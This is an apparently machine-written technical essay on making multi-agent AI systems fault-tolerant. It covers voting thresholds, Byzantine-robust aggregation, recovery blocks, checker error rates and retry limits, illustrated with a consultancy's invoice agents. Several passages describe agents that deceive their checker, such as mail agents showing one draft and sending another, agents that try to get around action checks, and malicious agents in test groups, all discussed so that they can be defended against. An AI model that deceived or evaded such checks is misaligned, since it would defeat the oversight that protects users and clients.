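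A one-number version is easy to follow. Suppose five agents estimate the hours that next month's work will take, at most one of them is faulty, and they return 35, 37, 38, 41 and 400. The average is 110.2, which is useless. Krum looks at each estimate's two nearest neighbours:

| Estimate | Two nearest | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 37, 38 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 37 | 38, 35 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
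| 38 | 37, 35 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 41 | 38, 37 | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| 400 | 41, 38 | 259,925 |

It therefore selects 37. Limiting the sum to near neighbours prevents an attack that Blanchard and colleagues describe. If the server chose the value closest to all the others, one faulty worker could send a huge value to shift the average, and a second faulty worker could send that average and be selected.

Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, so tolerating one faulty worker takes five workers in total. That is two more than 2f + 1, and the extra two are specific to Krum. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) uses another rule for combining gradients that needs only 2f + 1. Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring gradients. It had no proof of robustness until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz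 and colleagues, 2026) supplied one.

These rules give a weaker guarantee than masking. Krum may select a faulty worker's gradient, and the proof shows only that the selected gradient points, on average, in roughly the right direction. Even this requires the correct gradients to be tightly clustered relative to their size. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) point out in *Zeno* that gradients shrink towards zero as training nears its end, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

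A forecast of next month's hours only needs to be roughly right, but an invoice that is £40 out is wrong. Text is harder still, because two covering letters can be worded almost identically but differ in the one digit that matters.

### Testing outputs

If the checker can reliably test each output without comparing it to the others, it doesn't need a majority of the copies to be correct. It can test the outputs in turn and accept the first that passes. With at most f faults, f + 1 copies always include at least one correct copy, whereas f copies could all be faulty. The minimum is therefore f + 1, or three copies to tolerate two faults.

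The outputs do not have to match. Three differently worded letters can all pass, and the checker can use any of them. So the survey's objection about random variation does not apply here, but its point about verifiability does.

The checker can also run the copies one after another, starting the second only if the first fails. Suppose each copy is wrong on 5% of jobs, independently of the others. A checker that tests each result would run 1.05 copies per job on average and never more than two. A checker that compares results would always run two copies, and a third when they disagree, for an average of about 2.1.

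If the test is sound, safety doesn't depend on the number of copies. More copies only improve the chance that the user receives a correct answer.

The threshold depends on what the checker can test, and few tests cover a whole output. The checker can confirm that an invoice's total equals the hours times the rate, so two copies of the spreadsheet agent are enough to tolerate one arithmetic mistake. That test can't show whether the client's work really took 37 hours, so the checker has to compare that figure across copies, if there are any. Each threshold therefore applies to a particular claim in an output, and one invoice can contain both claims the checker can test and claims it can only compare.

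Zeno, the method proposed by Xie and colleagues, replaces comparison with testing in distributed learning. The server keeps some data of its own and uses it to score each worker's proposed update:

score = error before the update − error after it − ρ × (size of the update)²

The constant ρ sets the penalty for large updates, which do more damage if they are wrong. The server ranks the updates by score, discards the b lowest and averages the rest. The designer must set b in advance to at least the number of faulty workers. Any faulty update that survives then scores at least as well on the server's test as some correct one. The method needs only one correct worker, rather than a majority.

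Xie and colleagues tried this with 20 workers training an image classifier. In one experiment, 12 of the 20 sent their gradients with the sign reversed, pushing the model in the wrong direction. Zeno was the only rule tested that kept training from diverging. Krum's proof allows for at most eight faulty workers among 20. By the researchers' rough count, Zeno also took less computation than Krum, because the server scored each update on four examples, while Krum measured the distance between every pair of updates.

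Two features of Zeno's design carry over to AI agents. The server draws its test examples after the updates arrive, so the workers can't tailor their answers to the test. The server must also have data that represent the whole task, and a checker that knows the client's hours only from the calendar agent has no such data.

Zeno's test is noisy, so the server ranks the updates instead of passing or failing each one. A checker that must accept or reject a single invoice has no others to rank it against, so its error rates matter much more.

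### One agent for each task

Copies count towards a threshold only if they do the same task. The consultancy's four sub-agents would meet the 3f + 1 threshold for one fault if they all did the same task, but each task has only one agent, so n = 1. The mail agent, for example, can't vote on a spreadsheet.

When n = 1, both n = 2f + 1 and n = f + 1 give f = 0. The system cannot mask any fault, since a faulty agent's output is the only one available. The checker can still detect a fault if it can test the output. If it can only compare outputs, it can't detect the fault because there is no second output.

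The next table summarizes the cases. Every row except the last assumes that the checker is sound and that nothing leaves the system unless the checker releases it.

| What decides | Copies per task | For f = 1 | Effect of up to f faults | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker compares and needs unanimity | f + 1 | 2 | detected | correct outputs match |
| Checker compares and takes the majority | 2f + 1 | 3 | masked | correct outputs match |
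| Checker applies Krum | 2f + 3 | 5 | result stays near the right one | correct outputs cluster closely |
| Checker tests each output | f + 1 | 2 | masked | the test never errs |
| Checker tests the only output | 1 | 1 | detected | the test never errs |
| Checker has one output and no test | 1 | 1 | unnoticed | none |
| Several deciders must agree | 3f + 1 | 4 | masked | delays are eventually bounded |

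### When equivocation returns

The lower thresholds hold because each sub-agent sends a single version of its output to a single checker. A sub-agent that can also send messages elsewhere can equivocate again. For example, the spreadsheet agent could give the checker one total and the mail agent another. The checker would then approve a correct invoice, but the covering letter would ask for the wrong amount.

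This doesn't automatically raise the threshold back to 3f + 1. If the checker compares the finished letter with the approved invoice before releasing either, it will find the discrepancy, and it is still the only decider. The higher threshold applies when sub-agents have to agree on something among themselves and then act on it unchecked, as when the mail and calendar agents each promise the client a delivery date.

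Distributed learning shows the same pattern. With a reliable server, 2f + 1 workers can be enough. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) removes the server and lets the machines exchange updates directly, and the best possible threshold becomes 3f + 1. It also drops the assumption of a maximum delay, so the missing server is not the only difference. For language-model agents that exchange answers over a network, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adds conditions on which agents are linked, because the number of agents alone doesn't determine how far a faulty agent's influence can spread.

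Agents in such networks can nevertheless tolerate more faults than the threshold allows. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven language-model agents solved school mathematics problems with one to six malicious members. They often withstood more faults than the classical limit of fewer than one third, and in most network layouts they withstood six. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst possible behaviour and assumes nothing about what the messages contain. A likely explanation is that an agent can check a mathematical argument for itself. One correct agent among seven is the f + 1 case, with the recipients doing the checking.

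Clement, Junqueira and colleagues prove in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that, when messages have no maximum delay, agents that must agree among themselves still need 3f + 1 members even if faulty members cannot send conflicting messages, as long as they can misreport what others told them. For example, the mail agent could tell everyone that the calendar agent had said 40 hours when it had said 37. Signatures that any recipient can verify would expose this, but they don't stop a member from signing two versions. The threshold falls to 2f + 1 only when such signatures are combined with a way to prevent conflicting messages. A shared blackboard could provide both protections if it keeps one version of each entry and reliably records who wrote it, but it then becomes another component that the whole system has to trust.

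An agent that acts on outside systems can equivocate between the checker and the outside world. The mail agent might show the checker one draft and send the client another. Adding copies of the agent would not prevent this, because any copy with permission to send mail could do the same. The remedy is to take that permission away and have ordinary software send exactly the text that the checker approved. To protect confidential data, Yin and colleagues similarly prevent the machines that execute requests from contacting clients directly. The machines in between filter out any reply that lacks enough matching copies.

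The coordinator can equivocate too, by giving conflicting instructions to copies of the same agent. A language model that writes a fresh prompt for each copy might put "all hours in March" in one and "billable hours in March" in another. Two correct copies would return 37 and 20, and the checker would report a fault where there was none. Writing the instruction once and having ordinary software duplicate it removes this risk.

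If the coordinator may be faulty, the copies have to compare their instructions over links that bypass it, as the lieutenants do with their commander's orders. This agreement achieves little if the coordinator still decides what to accept, because it can ignore three matching answers and release something else. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes systems that respond to a faulty leader by starting again under a new one, so no single agent controls the final decision.

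El Mhamdi and colleagues replicate the central server in distributed learning. They use 3f + 1 servers and keep the number of workers at 2f + 1, with f counted separately for each group. One of their examples has four servers, one of them faulty, and seven workers, three of them faulty. To save communication, each worker normally downloads the model from only one server per round and checks it against models it received earlier. The extra servers are needed for this check, not because of equivocation. If workers contacted every server in every round, 2f + 1 servers would be enough.

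## Specialised agents that have no replica

The consultancy's four sub-agents do different tasks, so each is a group of one and they can't outvote one another. A fifth specialist, say for the bank's website, would be another group of one, not a spare for the other four.

Adding specialists makes the job more likely to fail, because every part has to be right. If each of the four agents is right on 95% of jobs, independently of the others, all four are right on 81%.

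Specialists occasionally overlap. If the client confirmed the hours by email, the mail agent can look up the figure, so the consultancy has two agents that can report it. Comparing their answers can reveal a discrepancy but can't show which answer is right. For all other claims, the designer has to choose among the responses in the table below. The table assumes that the checker recognises wrong answers, except in the last row, where it only counts votes.

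| Response | Agent crashes | Agent errs at random | Agent makes the same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject and stop | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| Retry the same agent | masked if it restarts | usually masked | no answer |
| Switch to an alternative built differently | masked | masked | masked unless the alternative shares the error |
| Swap in a similar spare | masked | masked | no answer if the spare shares the error |
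| Run several copies and vote | masked | usually masked | wrong answer accepted if most copies share the error |

### Rejecting and retrying

If the checker rejects the £18,400 invoice and stops, somebody will notice that the invoice is missing and can write it by hand. Until then, the mail agent can't write the covering letter, so the job stalls.

A retry helps when the error is random. A language model that swaps two digits in one attempt may well get them right in the next. A retry won't help if the agent misreads repeating calendar entries the same way each time, or if its password has expired. A note from the checker can sometimes correct a persistent error, but only if the checker has identified the cause. Each retry also gives an imperfect checker another chance to accept a wrong answer.

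### Recovery blocks

Software engineers met the same problem in ordinary programs. A program with a design error repeats the error whenever it runs on the same input, so neither retrying it nor running identical copies helps. Randell (1975), in *System structure for software fault tolerance*, proposed a structure called the recovery block, which keeps one or more alternative versions of a piece of code in reserve. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, describes how it works:

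1. The program runs the primary version, saving the old value of any outside variable before changing it.
2. An acceptance test, a condition that must be true of the result, decides whether the result is good enough.
3. If the result passes, the program moves on and ignores the alternatives.
4. If the result fails, or the version crashes or exceeds a time limit, the program restores the saved values and runs the next alternative.
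5. If no alternative passes, the whole block fails, and any larger block that contains it tries its own alternative.

For the spreadsheet agent, the alternative could be a short script that multiplies the hours by the rate and fills in a template. The invoice would be plainer, but the script would not swap digits. Melliar-Smith also suggests keeping earlier releases of a program as alternatives. A consultancy that moves its spreadsheet agent to a new language model could keep the old model in reserve, although two language models are more likely to make the same error than a model and a script are.

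All the versions have to pass the same test, which is a problem when the alternative does a simpler job. A test that requires the covering letter to mention the client's recent project would reject every standard letter. Shrivastava and Akinpelu, in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, point out that the shared test can be only as strict as the weakest alternative allows. They suggest putting a stricter test inside the primary version, so that a poor result from it still triggers the switch to the alternative.

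The test also has to be written for the task. Avižienis contrasts this with voting, where one generic rule can compare the outputs of any service. The consultancy would need separate tests for hours, invoices, purchase-order numbers and letters.

Tests that use little computation can miss errors. Melliar-Smith's example is a sorting program whose test checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. This takes less computation than checking that every item is still there, but it would accept 2, 3, 4 as the sorted version of 1, 2, 6. A test that checks only an invoice's total would similarly miss two wrong lines that cancel out. Melliar-Smith thought that a rigorous test might take about as much computation as the calculation it checks. It should also confirm that the program changed nothing else, so a test of the spreadsheet agent would have to look for altered cells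 outside the invoice.

Melliar-Smith's probability analysis shows why the quality of the test matters more than the number of alternatives. Suppose each version is wrong on 5% of jobs, the test accepts one wrong result in ten and never rejects a right one, and all errors are independent. About 0.5% of jobs then end with an accepted wrong result, whether there are two versions or ten. The second version does improve liveness, by cutting the share of jobs with no accepted result from 4.5% to 0.2%.

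Recovery blocks don't protect against errors that all the versions share, such as a misread specification. Melliar-Smith expected such errors to make up much of what remained in thoroughly tested flight-control software, and concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make it reliable enough. The analysis also excluded "intelligent" systems, "capable of determining their own goals and algorithms", because nobody yet understood them well enough to assess their reliability. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it is safer to apply the recovery-block structure to agents than to apply the analysis's numbers.

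### Spares with overlapping abilities

A larger system may contain several agents that can do the same kind of work. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a network in which agents advertise their capabilities and form a team for each job. The agent that assembles the team can recruit more than one member per capability. In PANDA's star layout, the one closest to the central design, an orchestrator assigns the parts of the job and collects the results.

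PANDA offers two ways to use the spares. With duplicate execution, the orchestrator sends one subtask to n agents, accepts the first successful response and cancels the rest. This survives n − 1 crashes but does not protect against wrong answers, because nothing compares the responses. Suppose three agents are each wrong on 5% of jobs, independently, and wrong answers take as long as right ones. The first response is wrong on 5% of jobs, whereas a majority of the three would be wrong on about 0.7%.

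The swap protocol instead replaces a failed agent with another that has the same capability, from the team or the wider network. To detect crashes, agents regularly ping one another, and if one doesn't answer, several others try to reach it before the network declares it dead. Pinging is better than treating a late answer as a sign of a crash, since a browser agent stuck on a slow website can still reply to a ping. For wrong answers, the orchestrator can replace an agent that "repeatedly fails to give a reasonable answer", so the protection depends on the orchestrator's judgement, as it does with any central checker.

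Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested both kinds of fault with ten agents answering questions that each required facts from two Wikipedia pages. When at least one agent crashed during every task, PANDA always produced an answer, though not necessarily a correct one, while Magentic-One and two other systems never produced any. In another test, one agent always returned an unrelated search result. PANDA's star layout still matched the expected answer exactly on 64% of questions, compared with 66.5% without a fault.

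That is a good result, but the fault was easy to detect. An orchestrator can tell that a page about the wrong subject doesn't answer the question, whereas an invoice for £18,400 looks like any other invoice. The network also had healthy replacements, which the consultancy lacks.

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) pays more attention to wrong outputs. It attaches a software proxy to each agent and routes all messages between agents through the proxies. Each proxy uses a language model to judge other agents' work against criteria that reflect what its own agent needs. This lets specialists test whether one another's work is usable, even though they can't vote on it. For instance, the mail agent's proxy could check that the invoice contains everything the covering letter has to mention.

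If an output fails, the proxy returns feedback and asks for another attempt. After a set number of failures, a separate "meta-agent" creates a new agent with a revised description of the role. An agent that exceeds its time limit is replaced straight away. Lee and colleagues measured how many of the affected agents the proxies identified in two software-development benchmarks:

| Fault | Desktop programs | Web applications |
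|---|---|---|
| Agent terminated | 100% | 100% |
| Agent's prompt garbled | 84% | 94% |
| Agent's output garbled | 82% | 75% |
| Attacker changes the task instructions to cause plausible errors | 52% | 92% |
| Attacker alters the output | 56% | 60% |

MA-Mesh thus handles both crashes and wrong answers, but it handles crashes much more reliably. The bottom two rows most resemble a plausible wrong invoice. These results come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and stronger models do better. When Lee and colleagues used the reasoning model o4-mini only in the proxies, detection of garbled outputs for desktop programs rose from 82% to 100%.

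The meta-agent replaces the agent but not the application it uses. In a test with unreliable tools, each agent had a 20% chance of receiving faulty tool responses. But an expired calendar password would affect every replacement, so the meta-agent could not obtain the hours by creating more calendar agents. The design also assumes that the proxies and the meta-agent stay available.

### Running several copies of one specialist

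The designer can also replicate a specialist by running it several times. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) does this for each small step of a job. The system normally runs five copies, preferably on language models from different companies, and adds more if their answers differ too much.

Patel and colleagues choose 2f + 1 copies over 3f + 1 because they count model errors as crash faults, reasoning that models don't actively try to defeat the vote. The term doesn't fit, because a crashed copy can't vote for a wrong answer. Still, 2f + 1 is the right number because a single judge compares the outputs.

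The reliability figures assume that copies err independently and that those that err rarely give the same wrong answer. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is about 0.12%. For thirteen copies, Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million, although their formula gives about one. According to an appendix, the rates were calculated from this formula, so they show what independent copies would achieve rather than how often the system erred in use.

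Patel and colleagues put the correlation between copies' errors at 0.42 for a single model, and at about 0.08 for models from different families. They also derive an upper bound on the error rate when errors are correlated:

error rate ≤ (1 − correlation) × (rate if independent) + correlation × (one copy's error rate)

With a correlation of 0.08 and a 5% error rate per copy, the last term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, and adding copies doesn't reduce it. Patel and colleagues state that the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but their own bound guarantees that it meets the standard only if the correlation is below 0.0001. Five copies don't come close to manufacturing-grade reliability, but they are still much better than one, since even the correlated bound is about a tenth of a single copy's error rate.

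The judge has to determine which outputs agree before it can count votes. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The judge then groups outputs whose lists have a similarity of at least 0.85, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the outputs, it wins. Otherwise the system runs four more copies and tries again, up to a total of thirteen copies. Finally, a language model picks the best output from the winning group.

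This method suits short answers better than letters. Two covering letters that differ only in the amount due are likely to have very similar embeddings, so the judge may put £14,800 and £18,400 in the same group. The language model that makes the final choice would then have to detect the difference without the help of a vote. It is safer to have each copy return the amount, date and recipient as separate fields, compare those exactly, and use embeddings only to compare the wording.

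Patel and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting jobs into steps that each have one correct answer, and they advise against using the system for creative work. But splitting doesn't help when the copies read from the same source. If someone forgot to enter a meeting in the calendar, all five calendar agents will agree on the wrong number of hours.

Five copies of the mail agent could also send the same invoice five times, which is another reason to let agents write only drafts and leave the sending to ordinary software.

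### Actions that cannot be undone

Rejecting, retrying and swapping all work best when the rejected output has had no effect. A recovery block can restore a program's variables, but Johnson warns in *Software Design Techniques* that recovery becomes complicated once the failed code has affected something outside the program. An invoice must therefore be checked before it is emailed.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a general form of such a check. Before a proposed action runs, ordinary software examines it and the current state, then admits or refuses it. If the software refuses, the agent learns why and can try again. For a terminal command, the software confirms that the program exists, that the command is well formed and that the program recognises each option. For the invoice, it could compare the recipient with the client's record and the attachment with the approved file.

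The designer must still decide what the software does when it can't determine whether an action is valid. Refusing such actions blocks some legitimate ones, while allowing them lets some mistakes through. Wrongly blocking an email to a client usually does less harm than wrongly sending it. *Look Before You Leap* also assumes that the agent makes only honest mistakes and that the component carrying out approved actions does so faithfully. An agent that tries to get around the check must be confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

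*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) applies a check before every step that changes the computer's state, even if the step is reversible, because there may be no later component to reverse it. Each check also shows whether the previous step worked, so the system needs no separate check afterwards. It therefore detects a failed step one step late, which is harmless when filling in a spreadsheet but too late for a sent email. The system also verifies actions against what is on the screen, so mail sent directly through a mail service's programming interface, which doesn't appear there, needs its own safeguard.

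The evidence a check uses matters as much as its timing. The spreadsheet agent may report that it has saved an invoice for £14,800 when the file still contains an old draft. A screenshot can also mislead, because rows may be hidden and a typed number can look the same as a formula's result. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a final check that uses only the user's original request and the state of the computer, not the agent's account of its work. In one calendar task, the downloads folder held a complete file of 14 events, but the check looked in the calendar's own storage and found that only eight had been saved.

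A checker that reads the real state can still miss wrong values. Yang and colleagues ran the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on 108 long computer tasks, and the check passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It was good at finding missing or unsaved work, but most of the errors it missed were wrong values that it couldn't work out independently. It did better when it could return to the source. In another task, it recalculated the status of 40 sales contacts and found one status that the agent had taken from an outdated record. A checker for the invoice should likewise open the calendar and add up the hours itself. It should do this before the mail goes out, whereas the StateAct check runs only when the agent declares the whole task finished.

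Even an approved action can go wrong if the coordinator can't determine whether it was carried out. If the mail server sends the invoice but the confirmation is lost, an automatic retry sends the invoice again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, handle this by checking the application's state before any retry. If the action succeeded, the system moves on, and if it didn't, the system tries again. If the state is unclear, perhaps because the sent-mail folder hasn't updated, the system waits and checks again.

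Each action also carries an idempotency key, a code that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore repeated requests. Mansoor and colleagues compared their method with a basic retry method in 300 simulated runs, half with each. They found that their method significantly reduced duplicate actions while completing about as many tasks.

The key is computed partly from the content of the request, so if the mail agent rewrites its letter before retrying, the key changes and the mail service will treat the second invoice as a different message. The retry has to reuse the approved text and the original key.

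## How a checker's error rates limit the whole system

The lower thresholds and most of the remedies so far assume a checker that never errs. A real checker accepts wrong outputs at rate b and rejects right ones at rate a. These rates, together with the share p of the sub-agents' outputs that are wrong, determine how much the user can trust the outputs it accepts.

Suppose the sub-agents return 1,000 outputs with p at 10%, and the checker has b at 20% and a at 5%. It accepts 20 of the 100 wrong outputs and 855 of the 900 right ones, so 20 of the 875 accepted outputs, or 2.3%, are wrong. In general:

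share of accepted outputs that are wrong = pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by b / (1 − a). Here that is 0.20 / 0.95, which cuts the odds almost fivefold. Strictness alone doesn't help, because a checker that rejects half of the wrong outputs and half of the right ones leaves the odds unchanged.

If a job has ten parts and each has a 2.3% chance of being wrong after checking, the probability that the finished job contains an error is 1 − (1 − 0.023)^10, or 21%. Without a checker, it is 65%. This assumes that the agents' errors and the checker's errors are independent from part to part. If errors cluster in a few jobs, such as those for a client with a confusing contract, fewer jobs contain an error but each bad job contains several.

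### Checking compared with voting

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derive the matching figure for three copies and a perfect voter. The majority is wrong if two copies are wrong or all three are:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 10%, this formula gives a failure rate of 2.8% per part and 25% for a ten-part job. It assumes that the copies fail independently and that any two wrong copies form a wrong majority. The second assumption is true of circuits that output 0 or 1 but pessimistic for invoices, where two wrong totals will often differ.

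| Check on each part | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Ten-part jobs with an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 65% |
| Checker, b = 20% | 2.3% | 21% |
| Perfect vote over three copies | 2.8% | 25% |
| Checker, b = 60% | 6.6% | 49% |

A checker that misses one error in five does slightly better than running three copies of every agent and taking a vote, and it also works for an app-specialised agent that has no copies. It would do worse than voting if its miss rate, b, were above about 25%.

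That break-even point depends heavily on p, because a checker removes a fixed proportion of errors while a vote roughly squares the error rate. If agents are wrong only 1% of the time, the vote is wrong on 0.03% of parts and the same checker is wrong on 0.21%. To match the vote, the checker would need b below 3%.

### When the checker has the agents' blind spots

The last row of the table describes a checker that tends to miss the very errors the agents tend to make. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula that shows how little overlap this takes. Let q be the share of all jobs on which the checker is unable to see an error of the relevant kind, perhaps because it has misread the contract, and let ρ be the correlation between that event and an error by the agent. Then:

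chance of an error that the checker misses = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = 10% and q = 20%, the square root is 0.12. If the two events are independent, the chance that both occur is 2%, so b = 20%. A correlation of one third raises that chance to 6%, so b = 60%. At a correlation of two thirds, the highest possible for these values of p and q, the checker misses every error the agents make.

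The first formula needs no such correction, because b already refers to wrong outputs. But testers have to measure b on errors the agents actually make, since a checker might catch 80% of planted arithmetic errors and still miss most cases where an agent misread a contract.

The value of b also depends on the model whose work is being checked. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write short programs, used a benchmark's original tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. Among the accepted programs, more were wrong when a weaker model had written them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed data from that work and found that the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when a stronger model had written them, which looks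 like the opposite result.

Both can be true, since a stronger model has a lower p as well as a higher b. In these experiments the fall in p outweighed the rise in b, but that may not always happen. If a better spreadsheet agent halved p to 5%, but the checker missed twice the share of its remaining errors, raising b to 40%, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong would fall only from 2.3% to 2.2%.

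### Retrying until something passes

A coordinator that stops at the first rejection loses correct outputs along with wrong ones. In Iyengar's analysis, a software-repair agent resolved 32.5% of its tasks with one attempt at each. Submitting only the repairs that a language-model verifier approved lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier also rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

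Retries recover those losses. Assume that each attempt is a fresh draw, with the same 10% chance of error whatever happened before, and that the checker judges each one independently. The checker rejects 12.5% of attempts, and Iyengar shows that the chance of ending with a right output after up to N attempts is then:

97.7% × (1 − 0.125^N)

The chance that the system accepts a right output is 85.5% with one attempt, 96.2% with two and 97.5% with three. More attempts cannot raise it above 97.7%, the share of accepted outputs that are right. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a cheap, weak agent with an imperfect checker cannot match a strong agent whose first answer is right more often than this limit, however many times the weak agent retries. Here, an unchecked agent that was right 98% of the time would beat the checked system.

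The result is much worse if the agent makes the same error every time, such as misreading repeating calendar entries. Every attempt is then wrong, and each has a 20% chance (b) of getting past the checker. The chance that a wrong answer gets through within N attempts is 1 − (1 − b)^N, which is 67% for five attempts.

This figure also assumes that the checker judges each attempt independently. A language model that samples its verdicts comes fairly close to this, especially if the agent words each attempt differently. But a fixed test gives an identical invoice the same verdict every time, so the chance stays at 20% however often the coordinator asks. The calculation also leaves out feedback, which can correct some persistent errors.

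If all the errors are persistent, the agent is wrong at every attempt on one job in ten and right at every attempt on the others. With a single attempt, this case is indistinguishable from the earlier one, but each extra attempt makes it worse.

| Attempts allowed | Persistent error gets through | Right output never accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 2.3% |
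| 2 | 36% | 0.25% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.01% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 67% | under 0.001% | 7.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 10% |

With no limit on retries, the checker only adds delay, and the error rate returns to the agents' own 10%. Retries need a cap because almost all their benefit comes from the second attempt, while the harm keeps growing.

A rejection is evidence of a persistent fault. Out of 1,000 jobs, the first attempt produces 855 correct acceptances and 20 wrong ones. The second adds about 43 correct and 16 wrong. The third adds 2 correct and 13 wrong, so an output that passes only at the third attempt is wrong 86% of the time. A coordinator that treats all acceptances alike does not use this information.

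Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their programming tests. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. The scoring gave +1 for a correct program, a penalty for a wrong one and zero for no program. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the scoring did not penalize computation. With larger penalties, the best number of attempts could be zero. The limit was higher for some model families, whose wrong acceptances rose more slowly.

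By the same scoring, the consultancy should allow a second attempt only if a wrong invoice costs less than about 2.7 times what a right one is worth (43 to 16). A third attempt would make sense only if a wrong invoice did almost no harm. Real agents make both random and persistent errors, so the right cap is somewhat higher.

Accepting wrong answers does the most harm where agents rarely succeed. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied problems that small models solved on only 1% to 9% of attempts, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (b = 5%), a problem the model can't solve has a 56% chance of ending with an accepted wrong answer within 16 attempts. Directing attempts towards solvable problems gained up to about 14 percentage points with a perfect checker, but that gain almost disappeared at b = 5%. Rejecting 20% of right answers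 did hardly any harm, because the model could produce another. According to Bae, the false-accept rate has to be well below the agent's success rate, so a checker that is good enough for easy problems can be useless for hard ones.

### The last component

Engineers faced the problem of an unreliable checker long before language models existed. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how accurate a machine could be if every part of it sometimes failed. Any output comes directly from one final component, so the machine can't be more reliable than that component.

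For a voter that itself gives the wrong result with probability ε, the error rate of a three-way vote becomes:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

When three copies of an agent are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote with a perfect voter is wrong 2.8% of the time. A voter with a 5% error rate raises this to 7.5%, and at a voter error rate of about 7.6%, the vote is no better than a single agent. These figures assume that the copies err independently of each other and of the voter.

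Von Neumann also considered long chains of such votes, each taking its inputs from the previous ones. If ε is small, the error rate settles slightly above ε. If ε is one sixth or more, the errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss, even when the original inputs were good.

The rate b can't be substituted directly for the voter's failure rate in this result. Von Neumann's voter writes the output, so its failure can turn three right answers into a wrong one. A checker that only accepts or rejects can let an error through only when an agent has made one. That is why only 2.3% of the outputs the example checker accepts are wrong, even though it misses 20% of wrong outputs.

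The system's error rate can't be lower than that of whatever writes the final version. Suppose the coordinator rewrites the accepted parts of each email as a single message and introduces an error in 3% of the emails. Better agents and a stricter check on the parts can't bring the share of wrong emails below 3%. Having ordinary software assemble the emails, as well as send them, removes most of this risk.

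Von Neumann avoided this limit by not relying on a single final component. In his "multiplexing" scheme, a bundle of many lines carries each signal, which counts as "yes" if nearly all the lines are active. A few failed components affect only a few lines, and with enough lines the designer can make the chance of a wrong signal as small as they like. But the consultancy's client receives one email, so at some point a single component has to turn the bundle into an action.

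### Why a simple voter is safer than a clever checker

Hardware designers avoid much of this problem because a voting circuit only compares three binary signals and passes on the value that at least two share. Lyons and Vanderkulk assume that a circuit's failure rate is proportional to its number of components, and take 0.999 as a reasonable reliability for a voter over one or two hundred hours.

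Their main example is a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, and so has only a 37% chance of finishing. Splitting the computer into 60 modules, triplicating each and adding perfect voters would raise the chance to 95%. With the imperfect voters, the same result takes 67 modules, only seven more, and about 3.2 times the original equipment.

The design also triplicates the voters. Each copy of a module has its own voter at its input, so a failed voter corrupts only one copy's output, and the next round of voting corrects the error. Lyons and Vanderkulk assume throughout that modules and voters fail independently.

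Splitting the computer into more modules improves reliability up to a peak of 98.8% at about 1,000 modules, when each module is as complex as the voter that feeds it. Beyond that, the added voters introduce more failures than they correct.

A language-model checker is often near that point from the start. To decide whether 37 hours is the right number to bill, it has to read the same calendar and interpret the same contract as the agents, and it may be the same model. Counting components is misleading here, since larger language models usually make fewer errors than smaller ones. But the judge of an output should still have a much easier task than its producer.

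Some checkers accept no wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of proof checkers, which can confirm each step of a proof without being able to find one. Ordinary software can check claims like these, or the arithmetic on an invoice, so the language model is left with the claims that need judgement, on which it is also most likely to err.

### A bound on how errors multiply

Banu offers a general limit on what a central checker can achieve. The "amplification factor" A is the chance that a job of n parts fails, divided by the chance p that one agent fails on one part. If the checker detects a share d of the errors, so that d = 1 − b, the bounds are:

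- without a checker: A ≤ n
- with a central checker: A ≤ n(1 − d)

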